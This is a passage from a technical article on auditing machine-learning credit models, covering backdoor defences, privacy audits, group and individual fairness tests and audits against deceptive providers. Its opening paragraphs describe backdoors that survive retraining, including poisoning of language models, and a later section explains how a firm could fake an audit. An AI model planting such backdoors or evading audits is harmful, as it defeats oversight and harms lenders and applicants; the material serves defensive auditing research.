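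**Control of training** avoids the need for detection. The lender can train the model itself, or require cryptographic evidence that the vendor ran the agreed training program. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing this evidence takes much more computation than the training alone, and that the lender must also make sure the random numbers used in training were generated honestly. The approach works if the vendor only supplies computers. It is much harder if the vendor also designs the training, as lenders often hire vendors to do.

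In some cases, the lender can also **remove a backdoor without detecting it**. The lender could train the purchased model further on its own data to try to disrupt any backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors survive this. Adding noise to each input can neutralise a trigger if the lender knows how large a change the trigger needs, but an attacker who expects the noise can prepare a larger change.

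Even training from scratch is not enough if the attacker designed the network's structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which a backdoor in the structure still worked 96.2% of the time after the testers reset and retrained all the weights. An ordinary backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time after the same retraining. A cautious lender should therefore choose the structure too, which is easy for a small credit model.

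An attacker who can only corrupt the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If those examples are enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training procedure. Kaneko's experiments on four language models fit this result. Obtaining such examples is hard for a defender, because a lender that has never seen an attack has no triggered applications to learn from.

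### Leakage of training data

A model can also reveal whose records its developers used to train it. If the lender trained its model only on past borrowers' records, anyone who finds out that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour once took out a loan. Trying to determine whether a particular record was in the training data is called a membership inference attack.

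Differential privacy limits what any such attack can achieve. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ only in one person's records. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon_{\text{priv}}}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon_{\text{priv}}$ is the privacy loss, and a smaller value means better protection. Papers usually write it as plain ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation radius. The number δ is a small allowance for exceptions, and pure differential privacy sets it to zero.

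An audit tests this limit with an attack. The tester trains many models, some with a particular record and some without, and has the attack guess which is which. The hit rate is the share of models trained with the record for which the attack guesses "present". The false-alarm rate is the same share for models trained without it. If $S$ is the set of models for which the attack guesses "present", the definition becomes an inequality that *That which we call private* (2019) uses to limit such attacks: the hit rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon_{\text{priv}}}$ times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. Rearranging gives

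$$\varepsilon_{\text{priv}}\ge\ln\frac{\text{hit rate}-\delta}{\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

If an attack has a hit rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the privacy loss at δ = 0 is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. When half the models were trained on the record, this attack guesses correctly only 54.5% of the time, but its guesses of "present" are right ten times out of eleven. Auditors therefore concentrate on attacks with few false alarms rather than on overall accuracy.

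The bound of 2.3 assumes that the tester knows both rates exactly. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that raw counts can be misleading, since one lucky hit and no false alarms would imply an infinite privacy loss. Using a lower confidence limit for the hit rate and an upper one for the false-alarm rate avoids this problem. With 100 hits in 1,000 trials and 10 false alarms in another 1,000, these limits are about 8.2% and 1.8%, and the audit shows with 95% confidence that the privacy loss is at least 1.5. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also fixes the attack before the final trials, so that the tester cannot choose the version that happened to do best in them.

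The number of trials also limits how much leakage an audit can reveal, as *UniAud* (2025) points out. With 1,000 trials of each kind, even an attack that makes no mistakes can establish a loss of only about 5.6. The audit in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) used 980,000 trained models to reach 99.9% confidence. *UniAud* and other recent methods reduce the computation by testing many records in a single training run. A small credit model may be quick enough to train thousands of times.

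Audits are most useful for checking a vendor's claim. If the vendor promises a privacy loss of at most 1 and the audit shows at least 1.5, the promise is almost certainly false. The code may be wrong even if the theory behind the promise is sound, so *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) audits differential privacy libraries. The software framework *PrivacyGuard* (2025) automatically converts attack results into a bound on privacy loss, so a team could repeat the audit for each new model.

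A model may leak private information even if an audit finds no leakage. A stronger attack might succeed, and an applicant with an unusual history may be more exposed than the people whose records the tester chose. Only a proof about the training procedure can put an upper limit on the privacy loss. Procedures with such a proof usually add noise during training, which can reduce accuracy.

### What each test can establish

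| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Search for adversarial inputs | A particular small change alters a particular decision. | That no such change exists when the search finds none. |
| Randomized smoothing | With a stated confidence, no change within the certified radius alters the vote's decision. | That the original model is robust, or that the decision is right. |
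| Scan for backdoors | The model contains a backdoor, if the tester can make a suspected trigger work. | That the model has no backdoor. |
| Privacy audit | With a stated confidence, the privacy loss is at least a certain amount. | That the privacy loss is below any limit. |

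## Testing from data whether groups are treated alike

The lender's group fairness specification allows the approval rates of groups A and B to differ by at most 5 percentage points. The lender can show that a decision is not robust with one altered application, but it has to compare rates between the groups to show that a model treats them unequally. It first has to decide which rates to compare.

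### Four measures of group fairness

In the table, $\hat Y=1$ means the model approves an applicant, and $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay. $S$ is the model's score and $G$ is the applicant's group.

| Measure | What must hold | Data needed besides group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid G=B)$ | Decisions |
| Equal opportunity | $\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=A)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=B)$ | Decisions for the people who would repay |
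| Equalized odds | $\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=A)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=B)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | Decisions and outcomes for everybody |
| Calibration | $\Pr(Y=1\mid S=s,G=g)=s$ for every score $s$ and both groups | Scores and outcomes |

Demographic parity compares approval rates, as the lender's specification does. Equal opportunity compares them only among people who would repay, and equalized odds adds the same comparison among people who would default. Calibration means that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of repayment in both groups.

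Rates rarely match exactly between groups, so a test measures the gap and compares it with a tolerance. For equalized odds, *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) uses the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 62.5% of group A and 55% of group B would repay a loan. In both groups, the model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default.

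| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Would repay (approved) | 5,000 (4,500) | 1,100 (990) |
| Would default (approved) | 3,000 (300) | 900 (90) |
| Approval rate | 60% | 54% |
| Defaults among approved applicants | 6.3% | 8.3% |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly, but its approval rates differ by 6 points. If it approves a share $t$ of the people who would repay and a share $f$ of the others, and the groups' repayment rates (their base rates) are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the gap in approval rates is

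$$(t-f)(p_A-p_B).$$

If the base rates differ, this is zero only when $t=f$, in which case the model's decisions are unrelated to repayment. The lender could close the gap by approving 120 more people from group B, but only 110 of those it refused would have repaid.

Approved applicants in group B are also less likely to repay. Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot have both equal error rates and an equal share of approved applicants who repay.

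Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Let $x$ be the average score of people who default and $y$ the average score of people who repay, and require both to be the same in the two groups. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people who repay in each group. For the lender this gives

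$$0.375x+0.625y=0.625,\qquad 0.45x+0.55y=0.55.$$

The only solution is $x=0$ and $y=1$, which means that the model predicts every outcome perfectly.

The lender therefore has to choose a measure before it can automate a test, and it cannot make that choice from data alone. If it thinks past discrimination caused the difference in repayment rates, it may prefer demographic parity. If it trusts the repayment records and worries most about wrongful refusals, equal opportunity is a better fit.

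Improving one fairness measure can make another much worse. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earns more than \$50,000. Its demographic parity gap between men and women was 17.2 points, and its equal opportunity gap was 7.5. When they trained a version to satisfy demographic parity, the first gap fell to 0.4 points but the second rose to 32.3. A firm could report only the first gap, so Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, urge testers to report every measure they computed.

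### An interval for the gap

The lender's sample shows a gap of 6 points in approval rates. The usual 95% interval is

$$(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n_B}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed approval rate and $n$ the size of each group. The interval runs from about 3.6 to 8.4 points. The tolerance of 5 lies inside it, so the data show neither that the gap is small enough nor that it is too large. With samples of this size and a 5% risk of error, the observed gap would have to be below about 3 points to show compliance and above about 7 to show a violation.

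The consequence depends on who has to prove what. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) start from the assumption that the gap is within the tolerance, which suits an outside auditor who wants to prove a violation. They note that an internal team may prefer to assume the gap exceeds the tolerance and test whether the data show otherwise. The same data would leave a regulator unable to prove a violation and the lender unable to justify a pass.

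Such borderline verdicts can change even when the model and the applicants stay the same. Zhang and Chu ran fixed models with different number formats and software, on data that included mortgage applications. In their main comparison, these settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the 5-point tolerance, and none of the other 43. They chose this split after seeing the results, but a second model gave a similar pattern under a rule fixed in advance. In one case, a less precise number format reduced the gap between men and women from 5.7 to 4.2 points and turned a fail into a pass. It also raised the share of people selected from 45% to 54%. When they made both versions select the same number of people, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again.

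Estimating a gap in approval rates to within 2 percentage points takes about 4,800 people per group when the rates are near 50%. The lender has 8,000 people from group A but only 2,000 from group B, so even unlimited data from group A would leave a margin of error of 2.2 points. With its current data from group A, the lender needs about 3,350 people from group B, which is 1,350 more than it has.

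Reaching a verdict can take far more. Singh and colleagues give the total sample needed to show that a true gap $\tau$ exceeds a tolerance $U$:

$$n=\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)}{\tau-U}\right)^2.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single decision, about 0.49 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and the formula assumes that the tester divides the sample between the groups in proportion to these values. With α = 5% and an 80% chance of detection, a true gap of 10 points requires about 3,100 applicants, and a gap of 6 points requires about 77,000.

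### Error rates and small groups

Equal opportunity and equalized odds use fewer of the lender's records, because each comparison covers only people with the same outcome.

| Comparison | People in group A | People in group B | Gap, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 8,000 | 2,000 | 6 ± 2.4 points |
| Approval of people who would repay | 5,000 | 1,100 | 0 ± 2.0 points |
| Approval of people who would default | 3,000 | 900 | 0 ± 2.2 points |

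The last two margins are narrow because rates of 90% and 10% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50%. If the model approved about half of each set of people, these margins would be 3.3 and 3.7 points. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues found that checking equal opportunity required about 1.6 times as many people as checking demographic parity. Rare outcomes widen the margins further. If 92% of both groups repaid, group B would contain only 160 people who defaulted, and the last margin would grow to 5.2 points.

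A model can also treat groups A and B alike while it disadvantages a smaller group, for example young women in group B. If the lender has only 50 such applicants, the margin of error on their approval rate is about 14 percentage points. Ferrara and colleagues calculate how extreme a small group's results must be to show a disadvantage. If the model refuses 40% of applicants overall, close to the lender's 41%, a group of 10 must have at least 8 refusals to show one. If the model refuses 90% overall, even a group whose members are all refused must have at least 35 members.

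One method uses the normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian interval for small ones. In experiments on criminal justice and census data, a fixed 10-point limit on the gap between groups flagged some small groups whose interval included zero. It also missed a smaller but statistically significant gap in a large group. The method corrects both errors, but a model should not pass just because the test finds no significant gap in a very small group.

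Looking for the largest gap among many groups creates the opposite problem. Suppose the lender divides 2,000 people into twenty groups of 100, all with a true approval rate of 59%. Chance alone will produce an average gap of about 18 percentage points between the highest and lowest observed rates. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a method by Cherian and Candès that repeatedly resamples the data to compute bounds for many groups at once. These bounds account for the search across many groups, but the lender still needs more data for a precise estimate for any small group.

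### Auditing decisions as they arrive

An auditor who watches decisions arrive can stop early when the gap is large. Chugg and colleagues adapt the betting test, described earlier for failure rates, to compare one applicant from each group at a time. To test for a gap of more than 5 points in favour of group A, the bettor's money is multiplied after each pair by

$$1+\lambda(\hat Y_A-\hat Y_B-0.05),$$

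where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.1, the money grows by 9.5% if the model approves only the applicant from group A, falls by 10.5% if it approves only the one from group B, and falls by 0.5% if it treats them the same. If the true gap is 5 points or less, the bettor cannot expect to gain. A second game tests for a gap in favour of group B. Each game starts with one unit, and the auditor reports a violation if either reaches 40, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

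With the best fixed bet, an audit would need about 360 pairs to detect a true gap of 15 points, but about 36,000 to detect a true gap of 6. The smaller gap exceeds the 5-point tolerance by only a tenth as much, so detecting it takes a hundred times as many pairs. A gap of exactly 5 points is within the tolerance, so no sample size would make the audit likely to report a violation.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a conventional test repeated after each new batch of data. They used data on credit defaults, a census and health insurance, and here the null hypothesis was no gap at all. Without a correction for repetition, the conventional test sometimes had a false alarm rate above 50%. The correction reduced the false alarms but made the test slower than betting. The betting test only detects violations, so to show compliance, the lender would have to bet against a gap of 5 points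 or more in each direction and win both games.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues built an audit that can find either a violation or compliance. After each decision, it compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance with how well they fit a gap within it. It stops when the likelihood ratio reaches about 16 in favour of a violation or about 5 in favour of compliance. If neither happens within 4,000 decisions, or before the test data run out, the audit is inconclusive. The table shows results from 20 runs on each task, with a tolerance of 5 points. Adult and ACS are census datasets.

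| Data and measure | True gap, in points | Average decisions used | Right verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| ACS, demographic parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |

For the largest gap, the audit used 95% fewer decisions than the 4,000 in a fixed-size test. The reduction was smaller near the tolerance, and the audit often gave no verdict where the fixed test gave the right one. The comparison favors the fixed test, which only checked whether the observed gap exceeded 5 points and had no "unknown" outcome. For equal opportunity on Adult, the fixed test also used all the data from which the researchers had computed the true gap, so it could not be wrong.

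An auditor may also see the model's scores, or its logits (the scores before the model converts them to probabilities). With logits, the audit for demographic parity on ACS used an average of 708 decisions instead of 2,349. But this audit compares average logits instead of approval rates, and two groups with the same average can have very different shares above the lender's decision threshold. For equal opportunity on ACS, the audit with logits usually gave no verdict, although decisions alone were usually enough to reach one. The stopping limits also have no exact guarantee, and in 10% of runs the audit wrongly reported a violation for an ACS model with an equal opportunity gap of only 0.9 points.

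### Missing group membership

The lender may not know which applicants belong to group B. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) notes that such missing data considerably hindered fairness audits of US loans other than mortgages. A common substitute, called BISG, uses a person's surname, where they live and census data to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group.

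Wrong guesses about group membership can hide a real gap or exaggerate it. Suppose the lender's proxy labels 400 members of group A as B and 400 members of group B as A, and these errors are unrelated to the decisions. The approval rates become 59.7% and 55.2%, so a 6-point gap appears as 4.5 points, which is below the tolerance. If the proxy instead mostly misses the members of group B whom the model approves, the gap will look too large. A more accurate proxy therefore does not necessarily give a more accurate estimate of the gap, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) reports from earlier studies.

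*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) finds that the error also depends on how sure the tester must be before assigning a person to a group. It proposes using the probabilities directly, so that an applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to group B counts as 0.7 of a member. This removes the arbitrary cut-off, but the estimate can still be biased. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes a correction, BIRDiE, that assumes surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. This assumption could fail if, for example, a surname also indicates that a family arrived recently and has a short credit history.

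Where the law permits, the lender could avoid these assumptions by asking applicants which group they belong to and using the answers only for testing. It would then have to consider whether respondents differ from applicants who do not answer.

### Outcomes known only for approved applicants

Unlike the lender in the running example, a lender that has not funded every applicant cannot measure equal opportunity from its own records. It knows whether applicants repaid only if it approved them, so the approval rate among those known to have repaid is 100% in both groups, and the test always shows a gap of zero.

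One remedy is for the lender to approve at random a few applicants whom the model would refuse, and give their outcomes more weight. If the lender approves 5% of them, each one counts as 20 people. Chugg and colleagues prove that their betting test stays valid with these weights if the tester knows the selection probabilities and every kind of applicant has some chance of selection. They tried it on insurance data in which regions were sampled unevenly, an easier problem than missing loan outcomes.

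This would be expensive, because the lender refuses 4,120 people in the example and would have to make about 206 loans that it would otherwise refuse. Only five or six of those borrowers would be people from group B who repay, and the lender's estimate of wrongful refusals in that group would depend on them. The lender can check demographic parity without knowing who repays, and it can check calibration for scores above 0.7 using only approved applicants, but neither check shows how many creditworthy people it refused.

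### A firm that shows the auditor a different model

An outside auditor also has to consider whether the firm's answers are honest. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about searches that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. Meta monitored the search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that appeared.

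A firm can fake a fairness audit by changing only a few of the decisions it reports. To reduce the measured gap by an amount $d$, it has to change a number of decisions equal to about $d$ times the size of the smaller group. The lender could reduce its gap from 6 points to 5 by reporting 20 of its 2,000 decisions on group B as approvals instead of refusals. To detect this, an auditor can include some cases for which it already knows the decision a real customer would get. But with 50 such cases among the 10,000, it would have less than a 10% chance of catching the lender.

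Godinot and colleagues have the firm commit to answers for a much larger set of cases, from which the auditor retrieves a random selection using a cryptographic method that hides its choice from the firm. The larger set alone does not improve detection, because the firm can change the same proportion of answers. But because the firm cannot see the selection, it must change a larger share of answers to bring the gap far enough below the tolerance to be confident of passing. In the experiments, this often roughly doubled the calculated chance of detection. However, the calculation assumes a number of changes that is enough to pass, and a firm that needed fewer would be harder to catch.

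A stronger remedy is to prove that the model the auditor tested also made the customers' decisions. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data:

1. The firm commits to a model cryptographically, so that it cannot change the model unnoticed, and proves that the model's gap is within the tolerance on a set of calibration data.
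2. Each customer receives a signed decision and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the application and the decision. The fingerprint reveals neither.
3. Later, the firm proves that the gap across all recorded decisions is within the tolerance. For a random sample from each group, it also proves that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's fingerprint.

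If cheating shifts the measured gap by $d$ and the auditor checks $\nu$ decisions per group, the firm escapes detection with probability at most $(1-d/2)^\nu$. For a shift of one percentage point, this bound is 0.7% with 1,000 checks per group and about five in a billion with 3,800. The second step took about a quarter of a second per customer, and the final audit of a simple credit model, with 7,600 checks, took less than an hour and a half on a laptop. *FairZK* (2025) instead proves fairness from a model's secret parameters and summary information about its inputs, which took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters.

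OATH assumes that the firm cannot invent customers and that real customers do not lie about themselves or conspire with the firm. It achieves fairness by giving each group its own decision threshold. A lender that used OATH unchanged could approve one applicant and refuse another who differed only in group membership, which would violate its individual fairness specification.

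## Proving that no individual is treated differently because of a protected attribute

Group measures compare averages, so they can miss discrimination that affects both groups equally. If a model refuses 5% of women because they are women and 5% of men because they are men, the approval rates can still match. Under the lender's individual fairness specification, changing only the protected attribute must never change the decision, so both kinds of refusal are violations.

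### A condition on pairs of applicants

Write an application as $(p,n)$, where $p$ holds the protected attributes and $n$ holds everything else, and let $f$ be the model's decision. The model is individually fair over a set $D$ of possible applications if

$$\forall (p,n),(p',n)\in D:\quad f(p,n)=f(p',n).$$

A counterexample is a pair of applicants who get different decisions although they differ only in a protected attribute.

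Biswas and Rajan (2022) also use two variants in *Fairify*. The first lets the other fields differ slightly, for example by five years of age. The second covers only part of $D$, such as people in sales who finished high school and work more than 50 hours a week.

Allowing slight differences makes the condition much stricter than it looks. If incomes may differ by up to \$500, a man who earns \$30,000 must get the same decision as a woman who earns \$30,500, who must get the same decision as a man who earns \$31,000, and so on. The model could not use income at all. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, avoid this by testing only pairs in which the model is confident about at least one of the two people, a condition they take from Athavale and colleagues. The lender could, for example, ignore pairs in which both scores are within 0.1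 of its decision threshold.

### Two copies of the network in one query

A robustness proof covers one application and inputs close to it, whereas an individual fairness proof has to cover every possible application and compare two runs of the model. Giving a robustness verifier the whole input space does not work, because it would then try to prove that all applicants get the same decision (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024, *FairQuant*).

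The usual solution is to join two copies of the network into one larger network. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, write out the construction. Let $W_P$ and $W_N$ be the first-layer weights on the protected attributes and on the other fields. The first layer of the joint network computes

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_P & W_N & 0\\ 0 & W_N & W_P\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}p\\ n\\ p'\end{bmatrix}$$

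and adds the original constants to both halves. Both copies read the same $n$, but one reads $p$ and the other reads $p'$. The copies stay separate in the later layers, and a final step outputs 1 if their decisions differ. The original model has a counterexample exactly when some input with $p\neq p'$ makes the joint network output 1, so a verifier needs to answer only one query about one network. Kim and colleagues gave a merged network of this kind to α,β-CROWN, the robustness verifier that won the recent competitions, and it found counterexamples in seconds.

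Most trained networks that use a protected attribute probably have a counterexample to individual fairness. If the attribute shifts the score even slightly for applicants at the decision threshold, and the other fields can vary continuously, then some applicant just above the threshold will fall below it when the attribute changes. A lender therefore learns little from a verdict of "unfair" and needs to know how many people the model treats differently, and which ones.

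### Splitting the input space

Fairify divides the input space into as many as 16,000 regions by splitting the range of each field. Within a small region, many neurons are always off. Fairify finds them with interval bounds and short solver queries, deletes them, and gives two copies of the remaining network to Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver. If Z3 returns no answer within 100 seconds, Fairify also deletes neurons that stayed off in 1,000 random trials and whose values looked small. A proof then covers only the reduced network, so the developer has to deploy that one.

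Biswas and Rajan tried this on 25 networks with 9 to 300 hidden neurons. The networks predicted income from census records, credit risk from German loan records, or whether a bank's customer would open a deposit account. With no neurons deleted, Z3 solved only one network in 30 hours. Fairify found counterexamples for 19 within half an hour each and for three more within an hour, but it proved none of the 25 fair.

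Fairify's results for separate input regions can still be useful. For one credit network, it proved 199 of 201 regions fair and found counterexamples in the other two. A lender could use such a model and send applications that fall in those two regions to a loan officer.

FairQuant chooses where to split as it goes. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with a small hiring network:

$$s=0.2\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1+0.5x_2+1.2x_3)-\text{ReLU}(-0.2x_1+0.7x_2+0.4x_3).$$

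Here $x_1$ is an interview score from 1 to 5, $x_2$ is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and $x_3$ is years of experience from 0 to 5. The network classifies an applicant as a hire if $s$ is above zero. There are 30 pairs to check.

1. Over all applicants, the bounds on $s$ are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include zero, so FairQuant cannot decide and splits on the interview score.
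2. For interview scores of 4 and 5, both lower bounds are at least 1. The network hires everybody in this region, so its 12 pairs are certified fair.
3. An interview score of 3 gives the same result for another 6 pairs.
4. For scores of 1 and 2, the splitting continues. Six of these 12 pairs turn out to be counterexamples. With an interview score of 1 and two years of experience, for instance, the network hires the woman and rejects the man.

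The final result is that the network treats 80% of the pairs alike and 20% differently.

FairQuant bounds the two copies separately, so it can never certify a region that contains both approvals and refusals. It can keep splitting until no such region is left if the fields are whole numbers, but if they are continuous, some region will always contain both, and a small share of the inputs would stay undecided even for a perfectly fair model.

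Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks, made up of Fairify's 25 and seven trained on the Compas dataset to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32, and Fairify found them for 20. FairQuant's slowest run took about eight minutes. The table shows five of the results as shares of the input space.

| Task | Fields | Hidden neurons | Time | Fair | Unfair | Undecided |
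|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 124 | 1.2 s | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| German credit | 20 | 50 | 9.7 s | 32.7% | 0% | 67.3% |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 300 | 71 s | 87.0% | 0% | 13.0% |
| Census income | 13 | 128 | 4 min | 19.1% | 0% | 80.9% |
| Reoffending | 6 | 10,000 | 101 s | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |

FairQuant can find unfairness and still report a zero in the "unfair" column. To save time, it stops splitting a small region once it has found a counterexample there, and it counts the whole region as undecided. In the second credit network it found 31,585 counterexamples. The reoffending network is by far the largest, but it has only six fields, so there is much less to split.

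These percentages treat every combination of fields as equally common, but some are more common than others among real applicants. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) found that changing a person's age could alter one census network's prediction for 21.6% of the people in the dataset but for only 3.7% of randomly generated inputs. For a bank marketing network, the figures were 1.1% and 6.7%. A lender should therefore weight the regions by how many of its applicants fall in them, which Kim and colleagues say their method allows.

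Many lenders would use a tree ensemble instead of a neural network, because ensembles often do better on tabular data. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which tests conditions such as whether income is below \$30,000. The trees divide the input space into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same score. Zhao and colleagues use a solver to find pairs of boxes that contain similar applicants but lead to different decisions. Their program gives upper and lower bounds on the share of inputs that the model treats fairly, and the user can stop it at any time.

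### Searching one path at a time

Huang and colleagues' tool starts from a particular applicant, runs the network, and records which neurons are on. A solver then looks for an applicant who would switch one of those neurons on or off, and the tool repeats the process with that applicant. Programmers call this concolic testing, from "concrete" and "symbolic". A basic version, which varies one applicant's protected attribute at a time, found counterexamples for 23 of Fairify's 25 networks. It missed one that Fairify had found, despite spending more than 14 hours on 1,500 starting applicants.

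The full tool, PyFair, searches the two-copy network. It found counterexamples in three census networks that developers had retrained to remove bias. In random samples, the retraining had reduced the share of people whose result changed with a protected attribute from 9.3% to between 1.0% and 2.6%, so a team that looked only at a small sample could have concluded that the problem was gone. Each search took four to seven hours.

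PyFair is much less effective at proving fairness. Huang and colleagues set every weight on the protected attribute to zero in five credit networks, so that it could not affect the decision. The weights alone are enough to show that these networks are fair, but within half an hour PyFair proved it for only two of them, which had 9 and 10 hidden neurons.

### Training a fair model or repairing an unfair one

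Trained networks are hard to prove fair, so *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) starts with an untrained one. A network that gives everybody the same answer is trivially fair, and one with tiny random weights is often easy to verify. Fairify proved all six starting networks fair, in 2 to 38 minutes each. During training, the program replaces some people's protected attribute with a random value, at a rate meant to make the attribute's effects on the weights cancel out.

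The networks had 124 hidden neurons, and the six datasets covered credit, income, health, law school and other subjects. Average accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 80.8% after ordinary training. Accuracy fell most on Compas, by 4.8 percentage points. Training took about 2% longer than ordinary training. In the test data, changing the protected attribute never changed a decision. After ordinary training, changing a law student's gender changed the network's prediction about whether they would pass the bar exam 74% of the time.

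The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem shows that each update keeps the network fair in expectation, but a real update uses a random sample and can depart from the average. Zhang and Sun tested the finished networks on held-out data but did not run a verifier on them, so a lender that needs a proof would still have to run one.

Ma and colleagues repair an already trained network. They choose 100 people from the training data and compute bounds on the network's internal values for everyone who differs from one of them only in a protected attribute. They adjust the earlier layers to tighten these bounds. A solver then finds the smallest change to the last layer that gives each person and all their counterparts the same decision.

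The proof covers only those 100 people and their counterparts, but the repair also helped others. Across nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the average share of people in the full datasets whom the model treated unfairly fell from 10.6% to 0.4%. Accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points, and a repair took 18 seconds on average. Four search tools found 84% to 95% fewer counterexamples after the repair, so the improvement does not depend on one search method.

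### Group fairness under a model of the population

A program can also prove that two groups have similar approval rates, but it needs a population model, which describes how common each combination of income, age and other fields is within each group. FairSquare, which Albarghouthi and colleagues published in 2017, divides the input space into boxes and adds up their probabilities under the model until its bounds on the approval rates are tight enough to show whether the rates are similar. VeriFair, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2019, draws random people from the model until it has enough evidence, so its answer has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

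The verdict can change with the population model even if the lender's model stays the same. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than \$40,000. Incomes in group A follow a normal distribution with a mean of \$50,000 and a standard deviation of \$15,000. If incomes in group B are also normal with the same standard deviation but a mean of \$46,000, the approval rates differ by 9 percentage points, so the lender exceeds its 5-point limit and fails. If the mean in group B is \$48,500, the gap is 3 points and the lender passes.

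Such a proof is still subject to sampling error, because its population model is estimated from data. The error is harder to see than in a test on held-out applications. A careful lender would repeat the proof for a range of plausible populations.

### Deleting the attribute

The lender can satisfy the strict specification without any of these tools by deleting the protected attribute from the model's inputs. The two copies of the network then read identical data and always agree. If a purchased model requires a value for sex, the lender can enter the same value for everybody. Neither Zhang and Sun nor Ma and colleagues compare their methods with this one, so their results do not show whether training or repair reduces accuracy less than deleting the attribute does.

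Deleting the protected attribute still leaves proxies, which are other fields that carry much of the same information. Suppose 1,200 of the lender's 2,000 applicants from group B live in one postcode, along with 400 of the 8,000 from group A. A model that refuses everyone in that postcode is individually fair in the strict sense, since it does not use group membership, but it refuses 60% of group B and 5% of group A because of their address.

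One response is to broaden who counts as similar. The original 2012 definition by Dwork and colleagues requires the approval probabilities of any two applicants to differ by no more than $d(x,x')$, a measure of how different they are for the purpose at hand. If the lender decides that where people live is irrelevant to a loan, two applicants who differ only in postcode are at distance zero and must get the same decision. Existing tools can check a simple version of this. One of Biswas and Rajan's queries treats people as similar whatever their marital status, and a lender could do the same with postcode. Ignoring postcode would also rule out legitimate uses of it, such as allowing for local house prices in a mortgage decision. Somebody has to choose the measure, and a verifier cannot check whether the choice is a good one.

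Causal definitions allow other fields to change along with the protected attribute. Under counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed, the lender asks what the model would have decided if the same applicant had always belonged to the other group, and so perhaps lived somewhere else and earned a different income. This can expose the postcode rule. But the answer depends on a causal model of how group membership affects those fields, and data alone usually cannot establish that causal model. If the lender's causal model omits the link between group and postcode, the postcode rule will pass the fairness check.

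### Counterexamples who could not exist

Some counterexamples describe unlikely people because the permitted ranges allow unrealistic combinations of fields. Biswas and Rajan give one who is 89 years old and works 59 hours a week. Other counterexamples describe people who could not exist, such as a woman listed as a husband, which can result from changing a married man's sex in census data. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) describes simple rules to exclude such impossible cases.

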